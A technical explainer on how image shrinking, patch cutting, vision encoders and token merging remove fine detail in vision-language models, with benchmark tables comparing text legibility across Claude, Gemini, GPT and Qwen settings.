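# Fine visual detail lost to image shrinking and patch tokens in vision-language models

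## How a picture becomes the tokens a language model reads

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use such models to read receipts, describe photographs, interpret charts and operate computer screens. Before an image reaches the language model, software shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit and cuts it into small squares. Neural networks then turn the squares into a limited number of visual tokens, the units of image input that the language model processes alongside the words of the question. This process can lose small text, thin lines, counts and exact positions.

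*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) describes a drone photo of a parking lot that measures 8000 by 6000 pixels, in which one car is 20 pixels wide. Shrinking the photo for Claude, Anthropic's model, leaves the car about 6 pixels wide. If Claude then gets the car's colour wrong, the user cannot tell from the answer whether the model misjudged the pixels it received or the shrinking had already removed the detail it needed.

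### From the file to the answer

The source image is the file as the user sends it, and the seen image is the grid of pixels that remains after all resizing. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, recent Claude models receive the drone photo at 2212 by 1659 pixels, which reduces it from 48 million pixels to 3.7 million. The downsampling factor is the ratio of the two pixel counts, here 13, or about 3.6 per side. The car ends up 5.5 pixels wide, and a painted line 2 pixels wide in the source would cover about half a pixel.

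The next step cuts the seen image into patches, squares that are often 14 or 16 pixels wide. A patch at this point is still only a block of colour values. The vision encoder, a neural network, takes each patch as one unit and turns it into a list of numbers called features. Its layers also mix in information from other patches, so the features for a patch of tarmac can carry some trace of the cars around it. The connector then converts the features into visual tokens of the length the language model works with, and it often merges neighbouring patches as it does so. In Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, two open models from Alibaba, one token stands for a block of 2 by 2 patches. That makes a token 28 pixels wide in the older model and 32 in the newer, according to Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*

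Claude's tokens are also 28 pixels wide, although *Vision*, Anthropic's general guide to image input, calls the whole block a "patch." The drone-photo car therefore spans about a fifth of a token's side. If it is as tall as it is wide, its 30 or so pixels share a token with about 750 pixels of parking lot.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the model as functions applied one after another:

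$$\text{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\text{LM}\big(\text{FLAT}(\text{CONN}(\psi(x)),\ \phi(\sigma))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the seen image as a grid of patches and $\sigma$ is the text of the question. The vision encoder is $\psi$, the connector is CONN, and $\phi$ turns the text into lists of numbers. FLAT puts the visual and text tokens in one sequence, from which the language model LM computes a probability for each possible next token of the answer. The formula doesn't include resizing, which happens before $x$. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes a longer pipeline that starts with preprocessing.

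The sizes below are for a seen image of 336 by 336 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues report the feature and token sizes, and the rest are calculated from a 14-pixel patch.

| Stage | What comes out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | seen image | 336 × 336 pixels, 3 colour values each |
| Cutting | patches | 24 × 24 = 576 patches, 588 values each |
| Vision encoder | features | 576 lists of 1,280 numbers |
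| Connector | visual tokens | 144 lists of 3,584 numbers |
| Language model | answer | one text token at a time |

The seen image in this example holds about 339,000 colour values, and the 144 tokens hold about 516,000 numbers, so in principle the tokens have room for everything in the seen image. If a detail is lost after resizing, it is more likely because the encoder and connector didn't learn to keep it than because the tokens lacked room. Resizing is more restrictive, since a photo with fine detail throughout must lose some of it when the number of pixels is cut to a thirteenth.

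*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) explains that information about the picture must reach the last text token in the sequence, because the language model uses the numbers at that position to select the next token of the answer. If it doesn't, the answer can be wrong even when the visual tokens accurately carry a detail such as a car's colour.

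Models implement this plan differently. LLaVA, an early open model, keeps 576 tokens for 576 patches, whereas Idefics2 compresses the same number of patches into 64 tokens. InternVL3 cuts a large image into tiles 448 pixels wide, turns each into 256 tokens, and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also takes features from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. The same image can therefore become quite different inputs in different models, which is why *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the harm from degraded images separately for each model.

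A few models have no vision encoder. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, that model uses a single matrix multiplication, with position information and some normalisation, to turn the image into input for the language model, which does the visual processing itself. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measures an encoder's contribution by training small models with and without a pretrained one and comparing each model's predictions from the real image with its predictions from a uniform grey one. On digits in answers about documents, the real image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points without it. Large public models without encoders do much better than the small ones. The arrangement of a document image improved their predictions by 0.53 to 0.76 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 0.65 to 0.82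 for recent models with encoders. These results suggest that an encoder helps a model learn to read fine print with less training, and that enough training can largely replace it.

### Why the number of tokens has a limit

Services shrink images because each token adds computation. When each token covers a fixed number of pixels, the number of tokens grows with the area of the image, so doubling the width and height produces four times as many tokens. The computation for attention, the operation by which each token draws on the others, grows faster because $n$ tokens form about $n^2$ pairs, so four times as many tokens form sixteen times as many pairs. Other parts of the computation grow in proportion to $n$, so the total computation grows at a rate between the two.

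At full size, the drone photo would need 286 × 215 = 61,490 tokens in Claude. After shrinking, it needs 79 × 60 = 4,740. The full-size photo would have 13 times as many tokens and about 168 times as many token pairs. At Anthropic's listed price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, it would cost about 25 cents instead of 2. Even an image of modest size can make up most of the input. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (2025) examines a setup in which 576 image tokens make up 77% of the language model's input.

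Long token sequences may also hurt accuracy. Schild and de Melo describe "attention dilution", in which uninformative tokens draw attention away from the few that matter. Their tests leave the size of this effect unclear. When they padded images with white space along one dimension only, accuracy fell by 5% to 18%. Padding along both dimensions produced more tokens but lowered accuracy by at most 10%. They attribute the difference to the unusual proportions of the first set of images. The amount of computation required therefore remains the better-supported reason for the limits.

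### Absent, or encoded but unused

A detail is absent at a given stage if no reader, however good, could recover it there. The definition applies to details and not to whole objects. At 5.5 pixels wide the car may well keep its colour, while its number plate is gone. When a model fails to report a detail that was in the source image, three conditions are possible:

- The detail is absent from the seen image. Resizing removed it before the encoder received anything.
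- The detail is in the seen image but absent from the encoder output or the visual tokens. The plate was legible in the pixels, say, and the features record only "a car".
- The detail is encoded but unused. A reader could recover it from the encoder output or the visual tokens, yet it does not shape the answer.

Naming the exact stage where detail is lost is useful because a connector can drop detail that the encoder kept. That detail can still be recovered from the encoder output, even though the language model never receives it.

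The last condition seems to be common. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Encoded but Unused* that it accounts for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. They use probes, which are small separate models that predict a detail from another model's frozen internal features. Their questions concern attributes such as colour, material and shape, and their other error category combines details lost in resizing with details the encoder dropped, so the percentages may not hold for small print in a shrunken photo.

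*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives a narrower example, using 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed when the image did. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished changed from unchanged images 72% to 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This shows that the encoders registered a change, but not that they recorded what had changed.

### What no later stage can restore

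The order of the chain puts a hard limit on every stage. Let $D$ be the detail, $S$ the seen image, $V$ everything from the image that enters the language model, and $A$ the answer. Each depends on $D$ only through the one before it, which makes them a Markov chain, $D \to S \to V \to A$. Mutual information, written $I(D;S)$, measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The data processing inequality then reads

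$$I(D;S)\ \ge\ I(D;V)\ \ge\ I(D;A).$$

In words, a processing step can preserve information about the detail or lose it, but cannot add any. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, from a course on information theory at Duke University, gives a short proof. It expands in two ways the information that $S$ and $V$ together hold about $D$:

$$I(D;S,V)=I(D;V)+I(D;S\mid V)=I(D;S)+I(D;V\mid S).$$

The final term is zero, because $V$ adds no information about $D$ once $S$ is known. The term $I(D;S\mid V)$ cannot be negative, so $I(D;S)$ is at least as large as $I(D;V)$.

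A detail that shrinking has erased may still be correlated with the rest of the picture. For example, a truck beside a fire station is more likely to be red. The useful version of the inequality therefore holds the context $C$ fixed, meaning the question and the surroundings that survive in the seen image. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* defines the conditional mutual information this requires. If $I(D;S\mid C)=0$, then $I(D;A\mid C)=0$ as well, so among photos with the same question and surviving surroundings, the answer is independent of the true detail.

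A correct answer doesn't prove that the detail reached the model, because the answer could come from context, prior knowledge or luck. Without evidence, the best guess is the most common value. If 40% of the cars in such photos were white, a model that always answered "white" would be right 40% of the time, even if it received no pixels of the car.

Loss is often partial. In that case, Fano's inequality, which Xie also derives, gives a minimum error rate that rises as less information survives. If a detail has 16 equally likely values (4 bits) and only 1 bit survives, at least half of all answers must be wrong.

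All of this assumes that the detail can reach the answer only through the image, and that the symbols cover that whole path. For Qwen3-VL, $V$ must include the features that enter at the language model's first three layers. For InternVL3, $S$ must include the thumbnail, which the software makes directly from the source image. A caption that mentions the colour would provide another path, as would a second request with a crop of the original. File metadata could also provide one, but Anthropic states that Claude receives none.

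Each condition needs a different fix. When the seen image lacks a detail, only new pixels help, such as those from a crop of the source image. When the seen image has the detail but the tokens lack it, giving the encoder the same pixels at a larger size may be enough; a developer could also change the encoder or the connector. When the tokens already hold the detail, the fix is to change how the language model is trained or how it uses the tokens.

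Ge and colleagues build a similar test. They give a model a series of second looks at the same region, from tokens it has already computed up to fresh pixels from the source image, and record which look corrects the answer with the least computation. The outcomes do not match the three conditions one to one. If enlarging the pixels the model received reliably corrects an answer, those pixels held the detail, but the first set of tokens may have lacked it or the language model may have failed to use it.

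Searching a model for the route from a visual detail to its answer makes sense only if the model encoded the detail but did not use it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a search, in which researchers corrupt the image and then copy in the internal values that the text tokens had when the image was intact. The model recovers the correct answer, so visual information can travel through the text tokens as well as directly from the visual tokens. If a number plate is missing from the image the model receives, any path that appears to lead from the plate to the answer carries context, prior expectation or noise.

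## What shrinking an image removes

Resampling turns one grid of pixels into another of a different size. When the drone photo shrinks from 8000 to 2212 pixels wide for Claude, each new pixel replaces a square 3.62 source pixels wide, or about thirteen pixels in all. The method used to combine their colours determines what remains of a small detail.

### Averaging and interpolation

The simplest method is averaging. The software lays the new grid over the source and gives each new pixel the mean brightness of the area it covers. Along one row, where $x(t)$ is the brightness at position $t$ in the source and $r = 8000/2212 \approx 3.62$, new pixel number $j$ gets the value

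$$y_j=\frac{1}{r}\int_{jr}^{(j+1)r}x(t)\,dt.$$

If a vertical black line 1 pixel wide on a white page falls inside a single column of the new grid, it fills 1/3.62 of that column's width. The new pixels are therefore 28% black, or about 185 on the usual brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the line straddles two columns, they share the 28%. In both cases a faint grey trace remains. A black dot 1 pixel across makes a new pixel at most 7.6% black, because shrinking dilutes it in both directions.

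A fainter scratch, 20% darker than the car paint around it, would leave a difference of 5.5%, which camera noise could hide. But averaging also reduces noise. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, averaging 13 of them reduces it by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. A long line fades by the same factor, so it stands out from the noise as much as before. A dot fades by a factor of 13 and is much more likely to be hidden by the noise.

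Many programs use interpolation instead, which estimates the brightness at a point from the nearest source pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted mean of the 4 nearest pixels. Bicubic interpolation uses 16 and gives some of them negative weights, which keeps edges sharper. Both work well for enlarging images, but in a reduction this large, bilinear interpolation would ignore most of the source pixels and completely miss about 45% of lines 1 pixel wide. Copying only the nearest source pixel would lose 72% of these lines and keep the rest fully black.

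Better software, including the Python library Pillow, widens the neighbourhood in proportion to the reduction, so each new pixel is a weighted average of all the original pixels near it. Anthropic's guide to coordinates gives the exact size of the shrunken image but not the filter. The 28% figure is based on plain averaging, so the line Claude receives may be somewhat stronger or weaker.

### Detecting one mark and resolving two

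Repeating patterns have a stricter limit, called the sampling limit or Nyquist limit. To record stripes, a grid needs at least two samples per repeat, one for the dark part and one for the light. With one sample every 3.62 source pixels, the finest stripes it can record repeat every 7.2 source pixels.

Stripes finer than the limit can produce a false pattern, called aliasing. Suppose 2,000 black stripes run across the drone photo, each 2 pixels wide and followed by 2 pixels of white. If the software copies one source pixel for each of the 2,212 new columns, the sampled positions shift gradually relative to the stripes, and the result shows 2,212 − 2,000 = 212 broad stripes. A person or model could count these correctly and still underestimate the number in the scene by a factor of about nine. Averaging the source pixels weakens the false pattern, because each new column covers nearly a whole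 black-and-white repeat and comes out between 45% and 55% black. Stronger smoothing would leave an even grey, but none of these methods preserves the true spacing.

Detecting a mark is therefore easier than telling two apart. Two black lines, each 1 pixel wide and separated by a 1-pixel gap, can fit inside one new column, which then comes out 55% black. A single line 2 pixels wide also gives 55%. Someone looking at the seen image can tell that something dark is there, but not how many lines there are. The same happens to the bars of a distant fence or the curves in a crowded chart.

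Shrinking preserves the position of a lone line better. If the line leaves one pixel column of the shrunken image 21% black and the next 7% black, three quarters of its width fell in the first column, which fixes its position to a fraction of a source pixel. This works only if the reader already knows that there is one line and how wide and dark it was.

### What each service does to a 12-megapixel photo

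How much an image shrinks depends on the service. The table below uses a 4000 by 3000 pixel photo, a common size for a phone camera. Vohra and Xu give the sizes at which most services pass the photo to the model, and the last row follows from the resizing code in Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding*. The sampling limit in the last column is twice the reduction per side.

| Service and setting | Rule | Seen image | Downsampling factor | Sampling limit, source pixels |
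|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | long side up to 2,576 pixels, up to 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Earlier Claude models | long side up to 1,568 pixels, up to 1,568 tokens | 1270 × 952 | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini, default or high | up to 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 pixels wide | about 3 | about 3.5 |
| Gemini, ultra high | up to 2,240 tokens | about 3,400 pixels wide | about 1.4 | about 2.4 |
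| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | full size, rejected above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, high | up to 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as Vohra and Xu used it | up to 16,384 tokens | 4000 × 3008 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7 and earlier on Alibaba Cloud, default | up to 2,621,440 pixels | 1856 × 1376 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The vendors' documentation mostly matches these rules. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives the same two limits for Claude. The token limit decides the size of nearly all photos, so an image can be shrunk even when both sides are within the length limit. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 by 1520 pixels, and both sides are under the older limit of 1,568. But it would need 2,145 tokens, so earlier Claude models receive it at 924 by 1307, while newer ones receive it at full size. Claude's service normally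 shrinks images without warning, but developers can have it return an error instead.

OpenAI's guide *Images and vision* covers GPT-6 Astra but not the two models in the table. Vohra and Xu worked out the rules for those two by testing, and their results match the guide's rule for Astra. At the default setting, the drone photo would need 47,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the service rejects it. Even a 6000 by 6000 pixel image is too large, according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*.

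OpenAI's default image handling varies by model, so if a developer switches models without changing any image setting, the same file can reach the new model at a very different resolution. For GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the service fits an image into a square of 2048 by 2048 pixels and then reduces the shorter side to 768, which leaves the 12-megapixel photo at 1024 by 768, a downsampling factor of 15. GPT-5.4 treats "auto" as "high", so it shrinks the photo by about the amount in the table's "high" row. For GPT-5.5, "auto" allows 10,000 patches, slightly fewer than the 11,750 the photo needs.

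Google's *Media resolution* confirms Gemini's token limits but gives no pixel sizes, so the Gemini widths in the table are estimates. The page covers Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, but Vohra and Xu tested only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 may fit a different number of pixels into the same number of tokens.

With Qwen, how much an image is shrunk depends on the host's settings as well as the model. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* lists a maximum of 16 million pixels per image for most of its models, enough to leave a 12-megapixel photo intact. The default limit is about a sixth of that, so the photo is shrunk unless a developer switches on a high-resolution option or raises the pixel limit.

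The token counts predicted by Vohra and Xu's rules matched those the services reported for every eye-exam image the services accepted. This is strong evidence that the rules are correct for Claude, OpenAI and Qwen, whose tokens each cover a fixed number of pixels. For Gemini, it confirms only the number of tokens.

OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* uses a handwritten insurance form to show that small email and phone fields tend to degrade before the larger names. Google, by contrast, says that higher resolution settings rarely improve text recognition in standard PDF documents. This may be partly because, at most settings, Gemini also receives the text stored in the PDF, which doesn't depend on the image.

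### An eye exam for vision-language models

Vohra and Xu tested how small text can be before these limits make it unreadable. In their eye exam, each image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label, on a plain grey canvas. A thick red ring marks the label so that the model doesn't have to search for it. The characters come from a set of 22 letters and digits without look-alikes such as O and 0, so the chance of guessing a whole code is about 1 in 5 million.

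The text comes in ten sizes, from 4 to 128 pixels in cap height (the height of a capital letter), on canvases of 1024 by 768, 2048 by 1536, 4096 by 3072 and 8000 by 6000 pixels. Each combination of size and canvas has 20 codes, so a model reads 800 images at each setting. Because every canvas uses the same text sizes, any difference between canvases comes from the canvas and what the service does to it. Vohra and Xu fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of codes that each model read exactly. They define the readable size as the cap height at which the curve reaches 50%.

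The table gives the readable size in source pixels for the main settings of the seven models. "Older limit" means that Vohra and Xu themselves shrank the images, using the rule for earlier Claude models.

| Model and setting | 1024 canvas | 2048 canvas | 4096 canvas | 8000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
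| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, older limit | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
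| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Claude receives the two smaller canvases at full size, but the 4096 canvas is shrunk by a factor of 1.85 per side and the 8000 canvas by 3.62, the same factor as the drone photo. Dividing Sonnet's smallest readable letter heights by these factors gives 3.5 and 3.3 pixels in the image it receives, compared with 4.2 and 4.4 on the unshrunk canvases. For Haiku, the four figures range from 4.0 to 4.8. Shrinking therefore accounts for most of Sonnet's rise from 4.2 to 12.0 source pixels, since the smallest letters it can read are about 3 to 4 pixels tall in the received image for all four canvases.

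Sonnet apparently reads slightly smaller letters after shrinking than before it, which may be partly an artefact of the test. The smallest text is 4 pixels tall, so on an unshrunk canvas the test can't measure whether a model reads 3-pixel letters. On the 8000 canvas, the same text shrinks to barely more than 1 pixel tall, so the test covers the whole range down to that size.

Comparing Claude's two limits tests this more directly. On the two largest canvases, the newer limit keeps 2212 pixels of width and the older one 1270, a ratio of 1.74. If shrinking explained everything, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratio on the 8000 canvas was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the 4096 canvas it was about 1.55 for both. Sonnet's 95% confidence interval for the 4096 canvas excludes 1.74, and Haiku's only just reaches it. The prediction therefore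 fits heavy reductions well but moderate ones less well.

Vohra and Xu also set a two-part test for each model and setting. Letter height in tokens had to fit the results clearly better than letter height in source pixels, and the readable sizes on the different canvases, measured in tokens, had to agree within 25%. Tokens gave the better fit wherever a service shrank images. Only Haiku, under both limits, and Luna at the high setting also met the 25% condition. Sonnet and Sol at the high setting narrowly missed it, with a spread of 25% to 40%. The exact cutoff matters little, because a small change in how Vohra and Xu fitted the curves moves both Haiku under the newer limit and Sol across it.

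These results also show that the text size a model can read is a poor guide to whether it can count lines as thin as the letters' strokes. In a plain typeface, a capital E has three bars and two gaps of roughly equal height, so its bars repeat every two fifths of the cap height. For that spacing to reach the sampling limit of 7.2 source pixels, the letter would have to be 18 pixels tall, yet Sonnet read half of the codes at 12 pixels. It can do this because it needs only enough of a grey pattern to choose among familiar characters, whereas there is no such list for counting unknown stripes.

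The exam is also easy because the text is black on white and the ring shows where to look. For a 7680 by 4320 photo, Vohra and Xu predict that text becomes readable at 10 to 13 pixels at default settings, for models whose services accept an image that large. Small print on a crumpled receipt would probably have to be larger. Sending crops of the source image recovers much of the detail that shrinking removes. When letters were far too small to read, the models rarely claimed to have read them.

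### What shrinking does not explain

Gemini's results don't fit a fixed number of pixels per token. At the high setting, Flash could read letters as small as 0.15 of a token tall on the 1024 canvas and 0.06 on the 8000 canvas. A token from the larger canvas therefore carried finer detail. At this setting, Gemini turns every image with 4:3 proportions into 38 by 28 tokens, whatever its size, so the token count is a poor measure of how many pixels the model receives.

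Vohra and Xu found that Flash behaves as if the service shrinks each image to a fixed long side and leaves smaller images alone. To estimate that length, they assumed that the ultra high setting does not shrink the 1024 canvas, on which Flash needs letters of 4.2 pixels. At the high setting, it needs letters of 13.2 pixels on the 8000 canvas, about 3.1 times as large, which implies that the image is shrunk to a width of about 2,550 pixels. The same calculation for the 4096 canvas gives about 2,300. At these widths, each token is 60 to 70 pixels wide, compared with 28 for Claude and 32 for OpenAI and Qwen. The 4.2-pixel result is close to the smallest size in the exam, so the true widths may be lower. Flash-Lite fits this explanation on the large canvases but not on the small ones, where it reads slightly better at ultra high than at high even though neither setting should shrink them.

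Qwen's results are harder to explain, because the readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels between the 1024 and 4096 canvases even though its host passed on the three smaller canvases at full size. On the 8000 canvas, the readable size rose to 15.1 pixels. That is an increase by a factor of 1.68, which nearly matches the host's reduction of 1.70 per side. Shrinking therefore adds the expected loss on the largest canvas, on top of another loss that grows with canvas size.

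One possible cause is the number of tokens, which rises from 768 on the smallest canvas to 12,288 on the 4096 one. Other results suggest that more tokens don't always make small text harder to read. Sol at OpenAI's default setting also received the 4096 canvas whole, and its readable size stayed between 4 and 6 pixels, although it misread some large text too. In Schild and de Melo's padding tests, models that process images at their original size, including earlier Qwen versions, hardly lost accuracy when white space extended the image in both dimensions. But the questions in those tests rarely depended on letters 5 pixels tall, so they might have missed a weakness that affects only the smallest text. Whatever the cause, Qwen can become unable to read a detail even though every pixel of it is still in the seen image.

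### Ordinary questions at twelve sizes

Many questions about pictures don't depend on the finest details, so shrinking hurts performance less on average than the eye exam might suggest. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by asking the same 1,200 questions about progressively smaller copies of each image. They drew the questions from 13 existing benchmarks and kept only images with both sides longer than 1,344 pixels. They also dropped questions that GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5 could both answer without the picture. After human review, 200 questions remained in each of six areas, including text recognition, fine-grained perception and mathematics. They tested each image at 12 sizes, with the long side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels.

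The table shows the percentage of correct answers at five of those sizes for the eight models in the study, all older than the models in the eye exam.

| Model | 112 pixels | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | 672 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
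| Kimi-VL | 36.9 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 40.3 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 36.3 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 33.3 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 40.4 |

Halving the long side of an image from 1,344 to 672 pixels removes three quarters of its pixels and lowers average accuracy by 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Halving it from 224 to 112 removes the same share but lowers average accuracy by 2.2 to 8.3 points. These figures are averages across tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues report that shrinking barely affects some tasks, while in others accuracy rises strongly with resolution.

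The results at the largest sizes probably understate the loss. Every source image was larger than 1,344 pixels on both sides, so even the biggest copy had already lost some detail, and the test can't measure the effect of that first reduction. OpenAI also shrinks images before GPT-4o receives them. Under its rule for that model, any 4:3 image more than 1,024 pixels wide is reduced to 1024 by 768, so the three largest copies of such an image would become nearly identical. GPT-4o's accuracy is indeed almost the same at those three sizes, at 55.7%, 56.0% and 56.7%.

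Accuracy doesn't always rise with image size. Qwen2.5-VL scored 60.7% at 1,008 pixels, 58.6% at 1,120 and 60.9% at 1,232. Li, Wang and colleagues measure this instability by adding up the absolute changes in accuracy from each size to the next. Qwen2.5-VL is the least stable of the eight models on this measure, at 29.9 points. But the sum also counts steady improvement, and most of what looks like instability is the benefit of having more pixels. Qwen2.5-VL gained 23.7 points between the smallest size and the largest, so only 6.2 points came from drops and the gains that offset them. MiniCPM-o-2.6 scores 22.2 although its accuracy never fell from one size to the next.

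## What cutting and merging patches keeps and loses

Resizing determines which pixels reach the vision encoder. Cutting the image into patches, encoding the patches, and merging the results into visual tokens then determine how much of the pixels' content reaches the language model. Losses in these steps might help explain why Qwen had trouble with small letters that its host had passed on at full size.

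### Cutting leaves room for every pixel

A patch 16 pixels wide holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a patch 14 pixels wide holds 588. Many encoders represent each patch with more numbers than that, so cutting an image into patches doesn't have to lose any detail. LLaVA's encoder uses 1,024 numbers per patch, Idefics2's uses 1,152 and Qwen2.5-VL's uses 1,280.

The encoder's first operation on a patch, the patch embedding, is a matrix multiplication. If $p$ is the column of 768 colour values, $W$ a learned matrix with 768 columns and 1,152 rows, and $b$ a learned constant, the result is

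$$e=Wp+b.$$

As long as $W$ never gives two different patches the same embedding, which means that it has rank 768, anyone who knows $W$ and $b$ can recover the pixels exactly:

$$p=(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}(e-b).$$

Training doesn't guarantee this. It can leave $W$ with a lower rank, or make some fine patterns so faint in $e$ that rounding errors hide them.

In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much detail survives in SigLIP2, the encoder family that Qwen3-VL builds on, by training networks to rebuild the image from the encoder's features at different depths. They scored the rebuilt images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is $20\log_{10}(255/E)$ decibels for a typical error of $E$ brightness levels. The score was 39.3 decibels right after the patch embedding, an error of about 3 levels out of 255, and 21.0 decibels after the last layer, an error of about 23 levels.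 After shrinking, the faint scratch in the drone photo was at most 14 levels darker than the paint, so errors of about 23 levels could easily hide it.

Over the same layers, the accuracy of classifying images from the features rose from 0.9% to 81.3%. The features become much better at representing what a picture shows, even as they record its pixels less accurately.

### What training teaches an encoder to keep

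The later layers can carry more pixel detail than they normally do, so limited capacity does not fully explain the loss. Yan and colleagues tested this by replacing the patch embedding with a random matrix and leaving every later layer unchanged. The random matrix preserved the pixels about as well as the trained one, at 39.7 decibels, but the score after the last layer rose from 21.0 to 24.7 decibels, which reduces the error from 23 levels to 15.

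Yan and colleagues conclude that the encoder suppresses detail because its training rewarded recognition. The random matrix only partly supports this, since an error of 15 levels is still more than five times the error at the start. Their next experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a second patch embedding to help rebuild the image and passed its output through the same frozen layers. A decoder given both the resulting features and the original ones could reconstruct images with high fidelity.

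The training objective also affects how much detail ordinary encoders keep. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP2 with its predecessor SigLIP, which has a very similar architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions, whereas SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict masked parts of images. The researchers trained a network on 115,000 photos to rebuild images from each encoder's last layer. SigLIP2's reconstructions were better at all four image sizes they tried.

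The score compares the original and rebuilt images using another encoder's features, so it mostly measures whether the content is right, not whether fine print is preserved. The two encoders were also trained on different parts of the same image collection, one English and the other multilingual.

Earlier, Gou, Felemban and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?*, tested a whole vision-language model, the early open model MiniGPT-v2, by training it to give the red, green and blue values at given coordinates in an image. Its CLIP-type encoder, like SigLIP, had learned by matching images with captions. When they trained the language model and connector but kept the encoder frozen, the answers reproduced only a blurry outline. When they trained the encoder as well, the average error fell by two thirds, from 20.38 to 6.65 on the study's scale. The target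 was a copy of the image only 64 pixels wide, so even the better model was far from reproducing fine print.

The frozen encoder was probably not the only limit. Gou and colleagues also had the model outline objects described by a phrase, and the original model scored 62.4. Further pretraining that included the pixel questions raised the score to 67.3 with the encoder frozen, and to 72.6 when the encoder was trained too. The first gain suggests that the frozen features contained some shape detail that the language model had not learned to use, although the pretraining also included other tasks.

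### Smaller patches or more tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Laws in Patchification* that cutting an image into patches often loses information irreversibly. They trained models to classify photos from ImageNet, a standard collection, using smaller and smaller patches. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, accuracy rose from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches to 83.9% with 8-pixel patches, and reached 84.6% when each pixel was its own patch.

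The last setting turns one small image into 50,176 tokens. Attention over them would have required too much computation, so they used Adventurer, an architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues had already shown in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) that transformers can work well with single pixels as tokens.

The sizes of patches and tokens don't show that detail is lost "irreversibly". Encoders of this size typically use 768 numbers per token, as many as the colour values in a 16 by 16 pixel patch. For a 224 by 224 image, both the pixels and the 196 tokens come to 150,528 numbers. Smaller patches might instead help because they increase computation. One training pass through ImageNet took 0.45 GPU-hours with 16 by 16 pixel patches and 115 with single pixels.

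Wang and colleagues tested this alternative by adding tokens without adding detail. They kept the 16-pixel patches but interpolated between the 196 tokens to make 12,544. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points, whereas making the same number of tokens from 2-pixel patches raised it by 1.9 points. Adding tokens is therefore not enough to produce the larger gain. But interpolated tokens are blends of their neighbours, so most of the extra computation goes to near-copies, whereas with smaller patches each small area gets its own computation. The test doesn't show whether smaller patches restore lost information or make existing information easier to use.

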